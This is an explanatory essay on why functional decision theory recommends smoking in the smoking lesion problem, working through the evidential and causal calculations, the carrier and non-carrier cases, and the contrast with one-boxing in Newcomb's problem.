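# Why functional decision theory says to smoke in the smoking lesion problem

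## What is the smoking lesion problem, and why do the two older theories disagree about it?

The smoking lesion problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what will follow. In the problem's imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but smokers die of lung cancer far more often than other people because a lesion both makes people love smoking and gives them cancer. The question is whether someone who would enjoy smoking, but cannot tell whether she has the lesion, should smoke.

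Philosophers have used the case mainly to contrast two rules of choice. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule to choose the act that would be the best news. An agent who applies it in the usual way doesn't smoke, because learning that she smokes would be bad news about her health. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule to choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Agents who follow CDT smoke, as do those who follow a newer rule, functional decision theory (FDT).

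### The case in figures

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, put numbers on the story. A person with the lesion has a 99% chance of developing a lung cancer that always kills. A person without it has a 1% chance. The agent can neither observe the lesion nor do anything about it. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, whether or not she dies soon, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000. (The dollars stand for utility, a measure of how much she values an outcome.) That leaves four possible outcomes:

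| | She escapes cancer | She dies of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| She smokes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |
| She refrains | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Smoking comes out $1,000 ahead in either column, so decision theorists say that it "dominates" refraining. The case is contested because most people in the top row are also in the right-hand column.

None of this is true of real cigarettes, which do cause cancer. The example is awkward because the reader has to keep supposing the opposite of a well-known fact. Reuben Stern makes the pretence plain by calling his version "Big Tobacco's Dream".

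### Fisher's hypothesis

In the 1950s, scientists seriously considered something like the lesion. Bradford Hill and his colleagues in London had found more cigarette smokers among lung cancer patients than among other hospital patients, and many people took this as proof that smoking caused the cancer. The statistician Ronald Fisher (1958), in *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes*, objected that smoking and cancer might share a common cause, a factor that produces both and so makes them correlated although neither causes the other. He proposed that this cause was the genotype. In his data on German twins, 24% of identical pairs differed distinctly in their smoking habits, compared with 51% of fraternal pairs, suggesting that genes influence who smokes. Fisher expected that the same genes also cause the cancer, but he did not show it.

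According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, tobacco companies promoted the story of a shared genetic disposition because they assumed that people who believed it would keep smoking. But the story was wrong. The US Surgeon General's 1964 report, cited in Cox (2004), concluded that smoking is a cause of lung cancer. Paul Stolley, in a 1991 review quoted in *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022), thought Fisher had been "unwilling to seriously examine the data".

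Only the logic of Fisher's side of the argument survives. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics*, Fisher (1958) pointed out that when A and B go together, A may cause B, B may cause A, or some third thing may cause both. If an experimenter assigns A at random, the last two possibilities are ruled out, because only chance determines who gets A. For smoking, he said, this would mean forbidding a thousand teenagers ever to smoke and making another thousand, picked at random, smoke at least thirty cigarettes a day, which nobody could do.

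Suppose that 1,000 people have the lesion and 1,000 don't, and that 600 of those with it smoke, compared with 400 of those without it. (These proportions are made up for illustration; the cancer rates are from Yudkowsky and Soares.) Of the 1,000 smokers, about 594 with the lesion and 4 without it die of cancer, 598 in all. Of the 1,000 non-smokers, about 396 with the lesion and 6 without it die of cancer, 402 in all. Smokers die much more often overall, but the death rate is 99% among people with the lesion and 1% among people without it, whether or not they smoke.

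If an experimenter instead draws lots so that half of each group smokes, the smokers include 500 people with the lesion and 500 without, and about 500 of them die. The same is true of the non-smokers. Smoking and death are no longer correlated, although nobody's body has changed.

### Two readings of "if she smokes"

Those two counts correspond to two kinds of probability, and EDT and CDT disagree only about which kind an agent should use.

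The first kind is conditional probability. The probability of cancer given smoking is the probability of both together divided by the probability of smoking. In the population before the lottery, that is 598 out of 1,000, or 0.598. It measures evidence, which need not involve causal influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin of unknown bias. If the coin lands heads, that is a reason to expect heads on the next toss, though the first toss does not affect the second.

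The second kind is the probability under an intervention. Intervening on a variable in a model means setting it to a value and updating only what it causes. As Wolfgang Schwarz explains, an intervention makes a variable independent of its normal causes, which is what Fisher's lottery does to smoking. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation "do" for this operation. In the example, the probability of cancer is 0.5 given either do(smoke) or do(refrain).

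Followers of both theories maximise expected utility. An agent calculates the expected utility of an act by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability if she performs the act, then adding the results. The probabilities have to depend on the act somehow. Otherwise a student could reason that she will either pass or fail, that studying is a waste of effort in both cases, and that she should therefore not study. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives numbers for this example. The student has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. Passing is worth 1 to her if she studies and 5 if she doesn't, and failing is worth −8 if she studies and −2 if she doesn't. She should study, because studying has an expected utility of 1 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.1 and not studying has an expected utility of 5 × 0.2 − 2 × 0.8 = −0.6.

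EDT and CDT agree about the student, since studying is evidence of passing precisely because it helps her pass. They come apart when an act is evidence for something that it does not bring about. In symbols, with a sum over all the possible outcomes:

EDT: expected utility of an act = Σ P(outcome | act) × U(outcome)

CDT: expected utility of an act = Σ P(outcome | do(act)) × U(outcome)

Here P is probability, U is utility, and the vertical bar means "given". Under each theory, the agent should pick the act with the highest total. Some versions of CDT don't use "do" in the formula. Brian Skyrms, for instance, proposed that the agent list the possible states of everything outside her influence, work out how well the act does in each, and average the results, weighting each by the state's unconditional probability. The choice between these versions makes no difference in the smoking lesion problem.

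### The two calculations

The problem as stated gives the chance of cancer with and without the lesion, but an EDT agent needs the chance of cancer given that she smokes and given that she refrains. Those chances depend on how strongly smoking correlates with the lesion, which the problem doesn't specify. Yudkowsky and Soares use the simplest option in their model of an evidential agent, a perfect correlation in which everyone who smokes has the lesion and nobody who refrains does. The chance of avoiding cancer is then 99% given that she refrains and 1% given that she smokes.

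Refrain: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Smoke: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

The EDT agent refrains. She knows that giving up her cigarette will not remove a lesion or prevent a tumour, but her rule is to pick the action that is better news, and "I refrain" is much better news than "I smoke".

The CDT agent needs only one probability, her overall chance e of escaping cancer. Smoking does not affect the lesion or the cancer, so e is the same under do(smoke) as under do(refrain).

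Refrain: e × $1,000,000

Smoke: e × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Smoking comes out $1,000 ahead for any value of e. If she thinks she has a 50% chance of having the lesion, e is 0.5 and the totals are $501,000 for smoking and $500,000 for not smoking. If she is nearly sure that she has it, both totals are smaller, but the difference is still $1,000.

Causal theorists think the second calculation is clearly right, and they have a good argument for it. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a version of the argument for a different puzzle, but it also applies here. Suppose the agent has a friend who has seen her scans and wants the best for her. The friend will advise her to smoke whether or not the scans show the lesion, since she may as well enjoy herself. The agent knows what this fully informed friend would say without having to ask, and it seems odd to do the opposite. David Lewis complained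 that EDT amounts to managing the news, because the agent arranges to receive a good sign without changing what it is a sign of.

Evidential theorists defend EDT on general grounds. Conditional probability is a clear notion, whereas philosophers have long argued about what causation is, so a theory of rational choice has an advantage if it can do without causation. Causal theorists must also say that a rational agent may pick the less desirable of two acts, which sounds strange. These arguments are legitimate, but they support EDT as a whole and do little to make refraining from smoking look sensible in this case, which is why opponents of EDT bring it up so often.

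### How little correlation it takes

A perfect match between smoking and the lesion is a strong assumption, and one might suspect that the EDT verdict rests on it. It doesn't. Let r be the probability of escaping cancer given that she refrains, and s the probability of escaping given that she smokes. An EDT agent refrains when

r × $1,000,000 > s × $1,000,000 + $1,000

and dividing through by $1,000,000 turns this into r − s > 0.001. So she refrains whenever refraining raises the probability of escape, in the evidential sense, by more than one in a thousand. The threshold is just the value of smoking divided by the value of survival.

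Having the lesion lowers the chance of escape by 0.98, so the same condition requires the proportion of smokers with the lesion to exceed the proportion of refrainers with it by a little over a tenth of a percentage point. The table gives the totals for several degrees of correlation. The second row is the earlier population of 2,000.

| Smokers with the lesion | Refrainers with the lesion | EDT total for smoking | EDT total for refraining | EDT choice |
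|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | $11,000 | $990,000 | Refrain |
| 60% | 40% | $403,000 | $598,000 | Refrain |
| 50.2% | 50% | $499,040 | $500,000 | Refrain |
| 50.05% | 50% | $500,510 | $500,000 | Smoke |
| 50% | 50% | $501,000 | $500,000 | Smoke |

In the third row, the correlation is so weak that a survey of a few thousand people would probably miss it, yet the EDT agent still gives up smoking. In the last row, smoking is not evidence of the lesion, so her calculations match a CDT agent's. An evidential theorist who wants to smoke therefore has to eliminate nearly all of the correlation, which some think they can do.

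The threshold depends on the stakes that Yudkowsky and Soares chose, but the pattern does not. In the textbook's toy model, smoking is worth 1, cancer costs 10, and the chance of cancer is 0.8 for smokers and 0.2 for everyone else, so EDT scores smoking at −7 and refraining at −2. The tobacco companies hoped that people would keep smoking if they believed cigarettes didn't cause cancer, but a smoker who believed this and followed EDT would have had the same reason to quit as one who thought they did.

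### Newcomb's problem

Academic interest in cases like this began with a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already guessed her choice, and put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if the guess was that she would one-box. Nothing she does now can change what is in the box. EDT favours one-boxing because it is strong evidence that box B holds the $1,000,000. CDT favours two-boxing because it gets her $1,000 more whatever box B contains.

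The sums are those of the smoking lesion with perfect correlation: $990,000 against $11,000 for the EDT agent, and a fixed advantage of $1,000 for the CDT agent. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the EDT value of one-boxing. This must be a slip, since 0.99 times $1,000,000 is $990,000, and that is the figure they give when they work the same sum for an FDT agent.)

Allan Gibbard and William Harper distinguished the two theories in print in 1978, building on a suggestion Robert Stalnaker had made in a letter to Lewis six years earlier. They called the evidential quantity an act's "value" and the causal one its "utility", and argued that only utility should guide action. One of their examples has a common cause and no predictor. King David wants to send for another man's wife, but he has learned that kings who act unjustly tend to face successful revolts. A lack of charisma, which kings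 cannot acquire as adults, leads both to unjust acts and to being overthrown, and the injustice itself does not cause the revolts. David would abstain if he followed evidential decision theory, but he would send for her if he followed causal decision theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares credit the smoking lesion problem to Skyrms, in 1980, and credit Gibbard and Harper with observing that changing the labels in Newcomb's problem turns it into the smoking lesion. The disposition to two-box becomes the lesion, the prediction becomes the cancer, the empty box becomes death, and taking both boxes becomes smoking. In each problem, something the agent's physical act does not affect determines whether she gets the $1,000,000, and she then decides whether to take a sure $1,000 as well.

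Gibbard and Harper concluded that a consistent agent must either two-box and smoke or one-box and refrain. Anyone who thinks it foolish to give up a harmless pleasure for a good omen would then have to two-box and miss out on Newcomb's million. The FDT agent rejects this pairing and one-boxes and smokes.

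## How does functional decision theory reach the verdict to smoke?

An agent who follows FDT chooses the output of her decision function that would go with the best outcome, letting everything that depends on that output vary with it. When she imagines a different output, she imagines putting the cigarette down, but whether she has the lesion stays the same, so she smokes. This method differs from weighing an act as news or by its effects. Gibbard and Harper's pairing looks unavoidable if an agent has only those two options. The full calculation takes several steps and supports a narrower verdict than the one people usually quote.

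### Decision functions and what depends on them

A decision function is the mathematical function that takes an agent's beliefs and goals and returns an action. An FDT agent regards her deliberation as a calculation of such a function, much as a pocket calculator works out a sum. When she considers whether to smoke, she asks what would happen if this calculation returned "smoke" and what would happen if it returned "refrain". She is still choosing an act, but she does so by imagining different outputs of the function, not different ways of reasoning.

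Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, contrast this with asking which physical action would turn out best. The contrast would be idle if a function's output could make a difference only through one person's body. But the same function can run in several places at once, as two calculators can work out the same sum. MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), an edited exchange between Soares and an anonymous correspondent, therefore describes FDT as the rule to choose the output with the best effects "across all instances of that algorithm". (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked when they wrote their paper.)

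Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6,288 + 1,048. Anyone who sees 7,336 on one screen can be fairly sure the other shows the same number, although no signal passes between them. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence. One thing subjunctively depends on a function if it would be different had the function's output been different, whether or not a causal signal connects them.

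Causal dependence is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down whatever a calculator displays, she would have written a different number if the calculator had displayed one. Correlation alone is not enough for subjunctive dependence. Suppose the calculator in Paris is pink and another in Tokyo happens to be pink too. Had the scribe chosen a green one, the colour of the Tokyo calculator would have been no different.

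Smoking is correlated with the lesion because the lesion makes people want to smoke. An FDT agent still applies the same test to this correlation, asking whether the lesion would be different if her decision function had returned a different output.

### Where each theory intervenes

Yudkowsky and Soares treat EDT, CDT and FDT as versions of the same procedure. An agent starts with a model of the world. For each option, she makes a copy of the model and alters it to represent how things would go if she took that option. They call each altered copy a hypothetical. She then works out the expected utility in each hypothetical and takes the option with the highest. The theories differ in what the model has to contain and in how she alters it.

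An EDT agent conditions her model on the act, which keeps every correlation in it. A CDT agent intervenes on the act. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) shows how intervention works by writing the smoking lesion problem as a list of assignments, one line for each variable, in which causes determine their effects. To intervene on smoking, one deletes the line for smoking and writes "yes" or "no" wherever smoking appears in the other lines. Smoking does not appear in the line for the lesion, so the intervention does not change the lesion.

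An FDT agent performs the same operation one step earlier. Her model has an extra variable for the output of her decision function, and she intervenes on that. Set beside the CDT formula, hers differs in one place:

CDT: expected utility of an act = Σ P(outcome | do(act)) × U(outcome)

FDT: expected utility of an act = Σ P(outcome | do(function's output = act)) × U(outcome)

Yudkowsky and Soares write the function's output as FDT(P, G). P stands for the agent's probabilities and the values she puts on outcomes. G is her dependence graph, a diagram of which variables change when her decision function's output changes. The notation is circular, because the agent's model contains a variable for the result of a calculation that takes the same model as its input. This is harmless because she can have a variable for a result without knowing the result, and a theorem that Stephen Kleene published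 in 1938 shows how to build data structures that contain accurate representations of themselves.

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, describe FDT as a version of CDT with two changes. The agent intervenes on her decision rule, which is upstream of her decision, and she counts logical consequences as well as physical ones. If another copy of her decision rule is running somewhere, an FDT agent who imagines her rule giving a different output also imagines the copy's output changing, whereas a CDT agent holds the copy's output fixed. The two theories can disagree only if the rule's output affects something she cares about by a route other than her own act. The smoking lesion problem has no such route, so FDT and CDT agree about which act is better.

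FDT makes philosophers uneasy because it requires the agent to reason with counterpossibles, conditionals whose "if" part is logically impossible. Mathematics determines what a function returns for given inputs. If the agent's decision function returns "smoke", it could no more have returned "refrain" than 6,288 + 1,048 could have equaled 3,159. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no satisfactory theory of such conditionals. Instead, they give the agent a finished dependence graph and apply the do operator to it, which leaves open where the graph comes from.

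Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, asks why the supposition has to be impossible. The agent could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who smokes in this problem, and there are possible agents of that kind. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, makes a similar proposal. Most people do not know which function describes their own decision-making, so "my decision algorithm" can stand for whichever function the agent happens to run, and that could have been a different one. Kocurek thinks that an agent who reasons this way will still smoke. But because the lesion is part of what makes people the kind who smoke, she must ask what would follow from her being such a person, not what would explain it. Otherwise she will treat being that kind of person as evidence that she has the lesion, as an EDT agent would.

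### The argument with a single function

Yudkowsky and Soares first give the argument informally. The agent compares a scenario in which she smokes and has some chance of cancer with one in which she refrains and has the same chance. She prefers to smoke.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) contains a model of this kind, in which the decision function is the sole cause of the act and takes the whole structure of the problem as its input. The agent compares the results of the function's possible outputs, "smoke" and "don't smoke". Suppose she thinks she has a 20% chance of having the lesion. Using the cancer rates from Yudkowsky and Soares, her chance of escaping cancer is 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.794 whichever output she imagines. Refraining is worth $794,000 and smoking $795,000, and a CDT agent with the same beliefs would get the same totals.

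This short argument doesn't explain why smokers have the lesion more often than other people. If the function is the sole cause of the act, and everyone gives it the same description of the problem, then the lesion has no influence on who smokes. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this gap in their formal treatment by using two decision functions instead of one.

### Two utility functions, two decision functions

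Because the lesion makes people love smoking, Yudkowsky and Soares give carriers and non-carriers different utility functions. Carriers value smoking at $1,000, while non-carriers value it at minus $1, a slight preference not to smoke. Both groups value avoiding cancer at $1,000,000.

*Cheating Death in Damascus* lists an agent's utility function among the inputs to her algorithm, along with her probabilities and her observations. Carriers and non-carriers in the model all follow FDT, but they apply it to different values and may get different results. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore say that there are two decision functions an agent could be running, one for carriers and one for non-carriers. The lesion determines which one she runs. She cannot tell which it is because she has no access to her own utility function, though it is doubtful that a real person could be so ignorant of what she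 wants.

Three variables in the dependence graph have arrows running into the agent's act: the lesion, the output of the carrier's function and the output of the non-carrier's function. Her act is the output of the carrier's function if she has the lesion and the output of the non-carrier's function if she doesn't. Another arrow runs from the lesion to cancer, which also depends on luck, since one person in a hundred avoids cancer despite having the lesion or gets it without the lesion. Cancer leads to death. Death and the act together determine the outcome, which has a value. No arrow runs between the lesion and either function's output.

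In Newcomb's problem, the graph for an FDT agent has an arrow from her function's output to the prediction. Because of this arrow, relabelling the variables does not turn Newcomb's problem into the smoking lesion problem for her, as it does for EDT and CDT agents.

### The carrier's calculation

An agent who has the lesion computes the carrier's function when she reasons, so she intervenes on that function's output, though she has no way of knowing this. She needs two probabilities. The first, p, is her probability that she has the lesion, which must be more than 0 and less than 1 if she is unsure. The second, q, is her probability that the non-carrier's function returns "smoke". She needs q because, for all she knows, the non-carrier's function controls her act.

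With the lesion, a 1% chance of escaping cancer is worth $10,000. Without it, a 99% chance is worth $990,000. That gives her four cases:

| | Carrier's function returns "smoke" | Carrier's function returns "refrain" |
|---|---|---|
| She has the lesion (probability p) | $10,000 + $1,000 | $10,000 |
| She does not have it (probability 1 − p) | $990,000 + q × $1,000 | $990,000 + q × $1,000 |

She uses the carrier's values even in the bottom row, because those values are built into the calculation she is performing. The two entries in that row are the same because, if she does not have the lesion, the carrier's function does not control her act, so changing its output changes nothing.

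Weighting the rows by their probabilities gives the two expected utilities:

Smoke: p × ($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

Refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p) × ($990,000 + q × $1,000)

When she subtracts the second line from the first, everything multiplied by (1 − p) cancels, including q, and so does p × $10,000. This leaves p × $1,000, the probability that the carrier's function controls her act times the value of smoking. That is positive for any p she could have, so the carrier's function returns "smoke" and she smokes.

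Suppose that p is 0.2 and q is 0:

Smoke: 0.2 × $11,000 + 0.8 × $990,000 = $2,200 + $792,000 = $794,200

Refrain: 0.2 × $10,000 + 0.8 × $990,000 = $2,000 + $792,000 = $794,000

The FDT agent expects smoking to be worth $200 more than not smoking, whereas a CDT agent with the same beliefs and values would expect it to be worth $1,000 more. The CDT agent intervenes on her act, so she imagines herself smoking whether or not she has the lesion. The FDT agent intervenes on the output of her decision function, which affects her act only if she has the lesion, and she thinks that is 20% likely. She still smokes, because smoking has the higher expected value.

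It also does not matter how confident she is beforehand that the carrier's function will return "smoke", because the do operator overwrites that probability. An agent who has followed the argument will be almost sure of the answer, but she can still work out what the other answer would have been worth. An EDT agent who is certain that she will smoke cannot do this, because refraining then has probability zero and she cannot condition on it.

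The calculation relies on an assumption about counterpossibles. When the carrier imagines her function returning something else, she holds q fixed, as if FDT could change its answer for carriers without changing it for non-carriers. Schwarz asks whether one may suppose that FDT has a different output in one decision problem while holding fixed its output in another. Yudkowsky and Soares do not say, and Schwarz rightly points out that the details could matter.

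The carrier would still smoke if the two outputs had to change together. Imagining "smoke" would then mean imagining q = 1, and imagining "refrain" would mean imagining q = 0. With p at 0.2, smoking would be worth 0.2 × $11,000 + 0.8 × $991,000 = $795,000, and refraining would still be worth $794,000, so the margin would be $1,000 instead of $200. She gets the same totals if she follows Kocurek's proposal and supposes that whichever function she runs returns "smoke", as long as she holds the lesion fixed.

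### The non-carrier's calculation

Yudkowsky and Soares remark that the correct value of q is 0 and leave the reader to check it. The check settles what FDT recommends to everyone without the lesion.

An agent without the lesion is calculating the non-carrier's function, so she intervenes on its output and counts smoking as a loss of $1. She also needs a probability that the carrier's function returns "smoke". The correct value is 1, as the last calculation showed. If she too gives herself a 20% chance of having the lesion, her totals are:

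Smoke: 0.2 × ($10,000 − $1) + 0.8 × ($990,000 − $1) = $793,999.00

Refrain: 0.2 × ($10,000 − $1) + 0.8 × $990,000 = $793,999.80

Refraining is ahead by 80 cents, or in general by (1 − p) × $1. The non-carrier's function returns "refrain", which confirms that q is 0. As in the carrier's case, her probability for the other function's output appears in both totals and cancels, so an error in it would not change her choice.

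Formally, then, carriers smoke under FDT and non-carriers do not. This is narrower than the slogan that FDT agents smoke in the smoking lesion problem. Yudkowsky and Soares work out only the carrier's side in full before concluding that FDT prescribes smoking, so readers can easily take the conclusion as advice to everyone. In their model it applies only to carriers, because only they enjoy smoking. The slogan does fit the agent in the original story, since she enjoys smoking.

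The value of minus $1 gives non-carriers a slight reason not to smoke, which is needed to keep smoking correlated with the lesion among FDT agents. If non-carriers valued smoking at plus $1, their function would return "smoke" as well. Every FDT agent would then smoke, and smoking would no longer be a sign of the lesion among them.

### Which way the dependence runs

The lesion does not affect the output of an FDT agent's algorithm. This is the strictly true part of the summary that FDT agents smoke because the lesion affects their desires and not their algorithm's output. *Cheating Death in Damascus* discusses a related case, in which a brain lesion makes people more likely to shoot at a despot and also makes them miss. Levinstein and Soares point out that the lesion cannot lie upstream of the FDT function's output. Given a particular set of probabilities, a utility function and a graph,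 that output is a mathematical fact, which brain damage cannot change. Likewise, in the smoking lesion problem, the carrier's function returns "smoke" even if nobody has the lesion and nobody ever runs the function.

The lesion still affects what people decide, because it changes their desires, and desires are inputs to the decision. Imagine 1,000 FDT agents, of whom 200 have the lesion. The 200 carriers smoke, and about 198 of them (99%) die of cancer. The other 800 don't smoke, and about 8 of them (1%) die of cancer. Smoking is perfectly correlated with the lesion among these agents, and the same correlation led the EDT agent to give up her cigarette.

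Suppose the carrier's function had returned "refrain" instead. Nobody would smoke, the same 206 people would die, and 200 carriers would each lose a pleasure worth $1,000. That is an average loss of $200 per person across the whole population, the same margin the carrier found in her calculation.

The FDT agent smokes even though the lesion influences her act, because what matters is whether the lesion depends on her function's output. Kocurek argues that the agent's decision algorithm neither causes nor explains a lesion she was born with, so her chance of having it is the same whatever the algorithm recommends. The verdict doesn't rest on whether the lesion affects the output. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction doesn't affect the output of the agent's function, yet an FDT agent leaves the sure $1,000 behind because the prediction depends on that output.

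A CDT agent can disregard the lesion because it came before her act, which therefore cannot cause it. An FDT agent needs another reason, because subjunctive dependence can hold regardless of the order of events. Levinstein and Soares say that a prediction may depend on the output of an agent's function even if the predictor made it before the agent was born. A lesion could too. Suppose a doctor had foreseen how each child would one day reason about cigarettes, and had given the lesion to those whose reasoning would end in "smoke". The lesion would then depend on the output of the function, so an agent who imagined refraining would have to imagine herself without the lesion, and she would refrain. In the actual problem, the lesion comes from ordinary biology, which does not respond to how she will later reason.

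## Why does the theory smoke here but take one box in Newcomb's problem?

The argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem sounds just like the argument for smoking. Box B is already full or empty, the lesion is already present or absent, and in each problem the agent can get another $1,000 without making anything worse. Nozick noticed the resemblance in 1969, using cases much like the smoking lesion. He asked people who take only box B what difference lets them ignore this argument in Newcomb's problem but accept it in the other cases. Nozick took both boxes himself, but he thought people who argue from those cases to Newcomb's problem should also explain why the right choice is clear only in those cases.

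In *Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky (2010) complains that later writers often neglected this question. Defenders of FDT have to address it because an FDT agent both smokes and takes one box.

### One model, two sets of names

Yudkowsky and Soares show how close the resemblance is by writing out Newcomb's problem as a model and then changing only the names:

| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion problem |
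|---|---|
| Predisposition: one-boxer or two-boxer | Lesion: absent or present |
| Accuracy: accurate or inaccurate | Luck: unlucky or lucky |
| Prediction: one box or two | Cancer: no or yes |
| Box B: full or empty | Death: alive or dead |
| Act: take one box or two | Act: refrain or smoke |

The numbers stay as they were. A predictor who is right 99% of the time becomes a disease that strikes 99% of carriers and spares 99% of everyone else. (The labels for luck suit only the carriers. A person without the lesion who escapes cancer, as nearly all of them do, comes out as "unlucky".)

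An EDT agent treats her act and her predisposition as evidence of each other. After the renaming, she treats smoking and the lesion the same way, so she refrains for the same reason that she took one box, with the same totals of $990,000 and $11,000. A CDT agent assigns some probability to box B being full, and her act doesn't change it. After the renaming, that becomes her probability of staying alive, and she smokes for the same reason that she took both boxes.

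Gibbard and Harper claim on this basis that a consistent agent must either two-box and smoke or one-box and refrain. They said that Newcomb's problem has the same structure as their story of King Solomon, a companion to the one about David. An agent who reasons by either of these models has to treat Newcomb's problem and the smoking lesion alike.

Mixing evidential and causal decision theory doesn't produce both answers when the stakes match. Nozick suggested in 1993 that people give some weight to evidential totals and some to causal ones. But the gaps between the totals are the same in both problems, so any fixed weighting favours either one-boxing and refraining or two-boxing and smoking. If the evidential totals get only 1% of the weight, for example, one-boxing and refraining both come out ahead by 0.01 × $979,000 − 0.99 × $1,000 = $8,800. Yudkowsky grants that such a mixture could explain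 why people one-box but smoke in the usual versions of the story, where the evidential advantage is smaller, but he argues that it can't explain the same choices when the stakes match those in Newcomb's problem.

### Why a prediction depends on the agent's reasoning

An FDT agent can't turn her model of Newcomb's problem into a model of the smoking lesion problem just by renaming the variables, because that model has an arrow from her function's output to the prediction. If she renamed the prediction "cancer", the model would wrongly imply that her reasoning about smoking affects whether she gets cancer.

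The arrow to the prediction needs a defence, since the predictor has already left and no signal from her choice can reach it. Yudkowsky and Soares begin with an easier case, a prisoner's dilemma against a perfect psychological twin. The agent and her twin, in separate rooms, must each cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects because her choice has no effect on her twin. Her twin reasons the same way, so they leave with $1,000 each. An FDT agent recognises that she and her twin are computing the same function, so both will do whatever it returns. She therefore cooperates, and they leave with $1,000,000 each. Lewis showed in 1979 that this dilemma is equivalent to Newcomb's problem, with the twin's choice in place of the prediction.

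The predictor might model the agent's reasoning in her head, in written notes or in a computer simulation. If she is good at predicting, her model will reach the same answer as the agent, just as two calculators of different makes give the same answer to the same sum. A 1% error rate weakens this connection but doesn't remove it, because the answer on a calculator that occasionally makes mistakes is still good evidence of what another calculator will show.

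The lesion contains no model of how the agent weighs a cigarette against anything else. She can therefore imagine her reasoning reaching a different conclusion while the lesion and its effects on her lungs stay the same. (A predictor who relied on some bodily sign, without modelling anyone's reasoning, would be a harder case.)

In Newcomb's problem, an FDT agent intervenes on her function's output, which changes both her act and the probable contents of box B. She therefore calculates the same expected utilities as an EDT agent. The EDT agent counts every correlation with her act, including correlations with lesions, whereas the FDT agent counts the correlation with the box's contents because the prediction depends on her function.

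An agent who follows functional decision theory takes only box B, even though she can predict her own choice and is therefore 99% sure that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares explain why she doesn't take the other $1,000 as well. She can't imagine taking both boxes without imagining her function returning "two-box", in which case the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left box B empty. This reasoning doesn't require her to believe that her choice causes anything in the past.

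They give a similar answer to the argument that taking both boxes dominates taking one. That argument compares the two acts while holding the prediction fixed, which they compare to imagining a working calculator displaying the wrong answer to a sum. They add that every theory has its own version of dominance, depending on what it holds fixed, and that by EDT's standard refraining "dominates" smoking. This is a fair point, but it won't persuade a causal theorist, who can agree that predictors model people and lesions don't, and still deny that this matters once the money is in the box.

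### Binding oneself in advance

Yudkowsky tries to show that the difference matters even to an agent who follows causal decision theory (CDT) and so thinks only about causes. He asks what she would bind herself to do if she had the chance beforehand.

His common-cause example uses chewing gum, so that readers don't have to forget what they know about tobacco. A gene makes people chew gum and also makes them prone to fatal throat abscesses, while the gum slightly protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewers die more often overall, but a CDT agent has no reason to bind herself to avoid gum, whereas she does have a reason to bind herself to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

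Yudkowsky and Soares compare the two problems by imagining a CDT agent who is offered two binding commitments. One, offered before the prediction, is to take only box B. The other, offered before any cancer spreads, is not to smoke. She gladly accepts the first. If the predictor can foresee a bound agent's choice as reliably as anyone else's, that commitment raises her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it. She would refuse the second even if it were free, because it leaves her chance of cancer unchanged and deprives her of pleasure she values at $1,000.

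The test does show that the renaming leaves something out, since a CDT agent treats the two problems differently if she can act early enough. It is less clear what is missing. In the table, the agent's predisposition corresponds to the lesion. Committing to take one box changes her predisposition, so the closest medical equivalent is an operation to remove the lesion, and a CDT agent would pay a great deal for that too. On this reading, the test shows that she can change her predisposition by making up her mind, but can't remove a lesion that way. This is close to FDT's own account of the difference, but it doesn't tell her what to do if she has missed the chance to commit in advance.

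The result doesn't depend on the lesion being there before the agent commits. In Yudkowsky's problem Newcomb's Soda, subjects in a trial are about to drink one of two sodas without knowing which. The chocolate soda produces a craving for chocolate ice cream that subjects can't detect by introspection, and the vanilla soda does the same for vanilla. Everyone who gets the chocolate soda will receive $1,000,000, and anyone who eats vanilla ice cream after drinking either soda will receive $1,000. Half the subjects get each soda. In the past, 90% of the people who chose each flavour of ice cream had drunk the matching soda.

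A CDT agent prefers to eat vanilla both before and after drinking the soda. An EDT agent prefers vanilla before drinking but chocolate afterward. Before drinking, she values committing to vanilla at $501,000 and committing to chocolate at $500,000, because her commitment isn't evidence about which soda she will get. After drinking, she values vanilla at $101,000 and chocolate at $900,000. She would therefore commit to vanilla in advance to keep herself from choosing chocolate later, just as a CDT agent would commit in advance to taking one box in Newcomb's problem. An FDT agent takes one box and eats vanilla, and would commit to the same choices in advance.

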